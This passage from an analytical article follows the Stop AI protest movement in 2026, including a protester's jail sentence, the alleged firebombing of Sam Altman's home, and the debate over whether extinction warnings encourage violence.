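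Kaufmyn could have received up to a year in jail and had guessed she would get about 30 days. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* reports that the court gave her 14. Mishaan said she would serve only seven, because each day in jail counts as two. The court also imposed fines and fees, which Kaufmyn could work off with 128 hours of community service, and ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. Mishaan planned to challenge that order.

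The jury found Kaufmyn guilty of interfering with a business, but according to Mishaan, Judge Michael Begert dismissed that charge "because of first amendment issues". If that is right, only three of her four convictions stood. Several later reports missed the dismissal. When Kaufmyn was in jail in August, Democracy Now! still listed interfering with a business among the charges she was serving time for.

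The Human Rights Research Center condemned the jailing in *AI Safety Protester Jailed as Political Pressure and Public Backlash Over AI* (Khan, 2026) and called on the authorities not to punish activists disproportionately for peaceful protest. Kaufmyn was not jailed for her opinions, which she could have kept expressing from the sidewalk. Still, a week in jail on top of the other penalties is a lot for a sit-in outside a closed office with no reported injuries.

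Kaufmyn had said before the trial that she was willing to accept the consequences and mainly wanted to spread the message. But she also said, "I'm not the one who should be in jail," in a remark that ynet published in Hebrew. She said from jail that technology executives know they are putting all of humanity at risk and carry on because they do not care about people.

### Was she the first person jailed for protesting AI?

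Kaufmyn surrendered at San Francisco's Hall of Justice on 14 August 2026, the day after her 69th birthday. She had planned to bring coffee and doughnuts for her send-off, according to *At 69, she's the first person jailed for protesting AI* (Shugerman, 2026) in The San Francisco Standard. The ynet article's headline called her the first person in the world jailed for protesting AI, while Democracy Now! said only that she "is believed to be" the first.

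Taken literally, the claim is wrong, because Reichstadter had been in San Francisco County Jail eight months earlier after protesting at the same company. But he was jailed for allegedly disobeying a judge's order, and no court had yet convicted him over the blockades. Kaufmyn was serving a sentence after a trial, and she may well be the first person to do so for a protest against AI development. None of the three outlets explains how it checked, and they could easily have missed a short jail sentence in another country.

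### From OpenAI's doors to City Hall

In April 2026 Sizemore told Goldman that Stop AI was still concentrating on protests at the headquarters of leading AI companies. When Kaufmyn announced her sentence in front of City Hall, she said the group was turning toward the city's legislators, because "they're the ones that need to stop those companies". She hoped to win over the whole Board of Supervisors, especially its president, Rafael Mandelman, whom she knew from City College and who had once come to her divorce party. The supervisors cannot ban superintelligence in California, let alone worldwide, so they could offer at most local restrictions and a public endorsement.

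Reporters who covered Stop AI in 2026 described its members holding press conferences and joining rallies, but no new blockade. The group took part in a "Stop the AI Race" protest in March. On 18 May, Cull (2026) photographed members talking to the press outside the federal courthouse in Oakland after a judge had dismissed Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Kaufmyn, at least, still sees civil disobedience as part of the plan, and told Morgan that she wanted people from every walk of life to take it up. But with a few dozen active supporters, the group may find it hard to sustain protests that lead to jail.

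Other people have since used similar tactics. Khan reports that more than 30 student activists occupied a building in Washington, D.C., that houses an OpenAI lobbying office, and that police arrested 13 of them. The activists were protesting about jobs, water use and the political influence of technology companies. Pho (2026) discusses people worried chiefly about AI safety in *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, an article for the local news site Mission Local. In December, Pho still found a gap between how urgent they think the danger is and how ready they are to take drastic measures.

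Stop AI members returned to OpenAI's offices on 14 November 2026 for a march organised by another group, Stop The AI Race. Middlebrook (2026), in *Protest calls for AI treaty*, counted more than 100 people, who walked two miles across San Francisco to demand that the American and Chinese leaders negotiate a treaty on AI. Michaël Trazzi, who founded Stop The AI Race, had started a hunger strike in London in 2025 after seeing Reichstadter's.

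The marchers' official demand fell well short of a permanent ban. One volunteer for Stop The AI Race said the aim was to "pace the frontier of AI development" so that people could still enjoy its benefits. PauseAI members also marched. Their Bay Area coordinator, Gregory John Ward, said he personally went further than PauseAI's policy and thought companies should withdraw some of the models they had already released, which is closer to what Stop AI has wanted from the start.

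## The dispute over extinction warnings and violence

Within days of the lockdown, other campaigners against AI disowned Kirchner. PauseAI US said it condemned violence and threats "categorically". It called Stop AI "a completely separate organization" and said the two had not worked together since Stop AI was founded. It said its own purpose was to deliver "a moral message, never a threat". PauseAI also disavowed Kirchner, and its chief executive, Maxime Fournes, told The Atlantic that people at its protests stand in one place, perhaps speak, and do not keep anyone from going to work.

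These replies dealt with tactics and membership, but Ellen, Stop AI's adviser, asked people to stop saying that AGI may kill everyone by 2027. Ellen also wrote of feeling responsible for not seeing that Kirchner "could act out to this extent", but pointed out that many people who expect extinction soon would never act violently.

Ellen could easily give up the date, having argued in 2024 that the danger was long-term. Giving it up was harder for Stop AI. According to City Journal, a magazine published by the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, the group's website called for a ban "to prevent human extinction in 1-3 years". Kaufmyn gave the same range at the courthouse on the morning members found Kirchner gone.

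### The attack on Altman's home

The dispute intensified sharply five months later. Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw an incendiary device at Altman's home in San Francisco, setting an outer gate on fire. Authorities say that less than an hour later, Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Spring, Texas, went to OpenAI's headquarters, about three miles away, and threatened to burn it down. Police arrested him there.

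Federal prosecutors allege that he travelled to California to kill Altman, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026). The federal complaint, as reported in OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026), says he had written about AI's risk to humanity and "our impending extinction". Ellis, Elinson and Li (2026) report in the Wall Street Journal article *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* that officers also found a manifesto that called for killing AI chief executives and investors.

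Moreno-Gama faces state and federal prosecutions. On 5 May he pleaded not guilty to the state charges of attempted murder and attempted arson. His public defender, Diamond Ward, told reporters afterwards that Moreno-Gama had been in a mental health crisis and that prosecutors had charged him excessively, according to Newsday. The federal charges concern explosives and an unregistered firearm. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that in June police were trying to identify a woman who had phoned his hotel two days before the attack to ask for a late checkout. They thought she might have helped him, though the request is weak evidence of a conspiracy.

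The most recent detailed account of the case is ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026), from 8 July. A judge had just scheduled the state preliminary hearing, which decides whether there is enough evidence for a trial, for 19 August. Ward said that Moreno-Gama had acute psychosis at the time of the alleged attack and was now receiving treatment. His diagnosis would allow his lawyers to seek diversion (treatment in place of prosecution), but Ward said they were not pursuing it for now. There is no known report of the August hearing's outcome or of a verdict in either case.

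### What the groups said about the suspect

Reporters soon found that Moreno-Gama had used the online forums of both PauseAI and Stop AI. Each group condemned the attack and said he had never been a member.

PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) gives the more detailed account. He joined its public server on Discord, a chat platform, about two years before the attack and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, but moderators warned him about one they found ambiguous. PauseAI said he had held no role and attended no events. It banned him after the attack. A moderator then began deleting his messages, the group's usual practice after a ban, but stopped when colleagues realised that investigators might need them.

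Goldman quotes one of the messages, from 3 December 2025: "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." Campaigners often write such things, and most of them mean a petition or a march, so even an attentive moderator could have overlooked it.

Stop AI replied on X on 14 April. It identified Moreno-Gama as the newcomer who had asked on its public forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned. It said he was told firmly that it would, and then stopped all activity there several months before the attack. The group committed its current leaders to nonviolence and said it "has always adhered to nonviolent activism".

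That is true of the group's protests, but the previous November Stop AI itself had accused a co-founder of assault. The commitment was more careful because it covered only the current leaders, so Stop AI did not have to defend what its founders had said, including Reichstadter's post about bullets.

Both groups say they enforced their rules, but the rules could do little more than keep violent talk off a forum. Stop AI heard nothing more from Moreno-Gama after it answered his question. It does not say that it told the police, and a single question from a newcomer would have given them little to act on. Stop AI was in a much better position with Kirchner, because its members knew him well enough to notice a change.

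Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's co-leaders, told Goldman that some members were anxious about being associated with the attack, but she concluded that nonviolent organising had become more important because it gives people "something other than violence to do". PauseAI similarly argued that without peaceful movements, frightened people would still be frightened but would act alone, with nobody to urge restraint.

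### How a warning might lead to violence

Weiss-Blatt had worried about this before either case. In December 2024, the researcher asked on Twitter whether Stop AI was "creating the next Unabomber", a reference to Ted Kaczynski, who killed three people in a bombing campaign against modern technology. The Techdirt article that followed Kirchner's disappearance gives two reasons for this concern.

One argument, made by Weiss-Blatt, is that people who believe the world is about to end find it harder to cope with everything else, and some of them become desperate. The other is that people who believe everyone is going to die may come to think that almost any act that might prevent it is justified, including violence. After the attack on Altman's home, Weiss-Blatt told Goldman that apocalyptic talk can radicalise "young, anxious followers, looking for purpose" even when nobody calls for violence.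 On this view, Elmore shares some of the blame. Weiss-Blatt accepts that Elmore never advocates violence, but says she is "raising the stakes about doom".

City Journal gives more weight to Kirchner himself and the people around him. Its writer saw him as a disaffected young man fixated on abstract visions of violence, and Stop AI as a community that gave the fixation a moral rationale. As evidence of the mood, the article describes a protest at which someone dressed as a robot with an OpenAI logo pretended to shoot a handcuffed man in the head.

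The article overstates its case against Kirchner. It calls him "an actual would-be assassin" and says that, by the group's account, he hit a member who would not let him buy a weapon with the group's money. Stop AI did not say in its statement what he wanted the money for. The article also treats as ominous his remark that OpenAI's executives should be charged with the attempted murder of eight billion people. In the longer quotation in Techdirt, Kirchner hoped "an aggressive prosecutor" would bring the charge, so at that point he wanted a court to deal with them.

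But City Journal's account complicates the case against the group. It says the only ingredient missing was a circle of supporters willing to look the other way, and it credits Stop AI with publicising Kirchner's disappearance and alerting the police. The people who raised the alarm had spent more than a year talking about extinction with Kirchner, and a man who had absorbed the same ideas alone, from books and podcasts, would have had no colleagues to do that.

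Émile Torres, a philosopher who has written a history of ideas about human extinction, made a more limited claim. Torres told The Atlantic that a person can have an apocalyptic outlook and still be committed to nonviolence, but that the outlook inclines people to think any measure might be justified. This claim does not depend on the person being a disaffected young man or belonging to a cult. It is also consistent with Stop AI's proposal, in which the group ruled out violence but accepted the collapse of infrastructure as better than extinction.

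The argument from justification is incomplete, however, because believing that extinction is near gives someone a reason for violence only if violence would work. The podcaster John Sherman publicly told Kirchner that violence "would fail miserably, with terrible consequences for the movement". An attack on one executive would leave the company's models and its rivals in place, and would make a ban harder to win. Someone who is desperate may not consider this, so the strain Weiss-Blatt describes probably matters more than the logic.

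### The objections

Mauro Lubrano, a lecturer at the University of Bath who wrote a book on anti-technology extremism, told Goldman that it is easy to conflate people who want to destroy technology by force with those who want a pause or regulation. He thought it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of campaign groups, and advised engaging with them. He gave the example of the Luddites, 19th-century English textile workers who, by his account, objected to the way machines were disrupting their lives and turned to violence after nobody listened.

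Stop AI is hard to place in this scheme because it wants existing AI models destroyed, but wants governments to do it by law. It still belongs with the campaigners, because Lubrano separates groups by whether they use violence, not by how much technology they would abolish.

Elmore was travelling to Washington to prepare for a peaceful demonstration and meetings with members of Congress when the attack happened, and she faced questions about the accused man when she landed. She told Goldman that PauseAI US was being "really smeared with a connection to this event". The man had posted on a public server that PauseAI runs for people worldwide, which is separate from the channels PauseAI US uses to organise, and had no further involvement. PauseAI called it "opportunistic" to use one individual's acts to discredit peaceful campaigning.

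Elmore is clearly right about membership. Thirty-four messages in two years do not make someone an activist, and PauseAI can hardly vet everyone who joins an open forum. But Weiss-Blatt's charge does not depend on membership. If the problem is what prominent people say in public, their statements could reach someone who never joined any group, and a group whose volunteers are well disciplined can still badly frighten a stranger.

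Ellen's point that most believers are peaceful has a similar limit. It shows that the belief alone is not enough to make someone violent, but the belief could still raise the odds, just as smoking can cause lung cancer even though most smokers never get it.

### One person's motives and the rate of violence

Critics and defenders are often discussing different claims. One is that talk of extinction influenced a particular person, and the other is that it makes violence more common.

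The evidence for influence is fairly good in Moreno-Gama's case, if the complaint is accurate. According to the complaint, he carried a document about "our impending extinction" to the home of an AI executive, so he probably did not choose his target at random. The defence's account of psychosis makes it harder to say how much the ideas contributed, but it does not rule out their influence, since a person in a psychotic state can still draw on ideas that other people take seriously. The document also does not show where he got the ideas. He could have found warnings of extinction on the two forums, in a bestselling book or in the public remarks of people who build AI, many of whom, as PauseAI notes, share the concern.

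Kirchner's case is harder to interpret. Friends told The Atlantic that he seemed to be suffering under the strain of believing that AI would almost certainly end human life, which fits Weiss-Blatt's account. But the only violence anyone has accused him of was against a fellow campaigner, after a quarrel and a refusal to give him money. According to Hall, Kirchner gave up on nonviolence because the movement was going too slowly. Fear of extinction would explain why he found the slow pace so hard to bear, but disputes over money also lead to violence in groups without that fear.

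Little can be learned from these two cases about how often people who expect extinction soon turn violent. To estimate that rate, a researcher would need to know how many people hold the belief and how many of them become violent, and then compare them with similar people who don't hold it. Two violent believers would be alarming in a group of ten thousand but unremarkable in one of ten million. Nobody has published such a comparison. The two cases are also known only because something went wrong, and believers who went home after a march made no headlines.

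Even a good count of attacks would not show whether extinction warnings create violence or redirect it. A troubled person who would have attacked someone anyway may choose an AI executive because people around him fear AI. The total amount of violence would then be unchanged, but OpenAI's staff would still be in more danger.

Threats against AI companies do seem to be rising. Ellis and colleagues describe a surge of violent rhetoric and report that San Francisco police have responded to several threats against employees of Anthropic and OpenAI. But they attribute the surge to a general backlash, of which concern about extinction is only one part. In April 2026 someone fired 13 shots at the home of an Indianapolis councilman and left a note reading "no data centers", according to Slashdot's *WSJ Reports on 'Hard-line Activists Ramping Up for the War With AI'* (2026), which summarises another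 Wall Street Journal report. Gunfire also struck Altman's home within days of the first attack, as Barr (2026) reported in *Man charged after allegedly throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO*, but the motive is unknown, so the shooting isn't evidence for either side.

Combs (2026), in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say*, reports that some experts blame the industry's own promises, because presenting AI as inevitable and disruptive can make people desperate. Weiss-Blatt makes a similar argument about strain, but about AI's critics rather than its promoters. The public has been hearing both messages at once, so no one can tell from a rise in threats which of them is responsible.

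Sizemore and PauseAI's defence is just as untested. Moreno-Gama had found two peaceful groups before he allegedly attacked Altman's home, and Kirchner had helped run one. Organising apparently did not restrain either man, though it may have restrained others who never came to public attention.

The dispute is partly about AI itself. Weiss-Blatt considers the predictions misleading as well as extreme, so toning them down would do no harm. Elmore thinks the danger is real and the public needs to hear about it, so a small added risk of violence would be a poor reason for silence. Ellen's appeal offers some common ground, because a campaigner can warn that AGI might kill everyone without naming a year. The near date is what makes slow, lawful work look pointless, and Stop AI's own adviser did not believe it.
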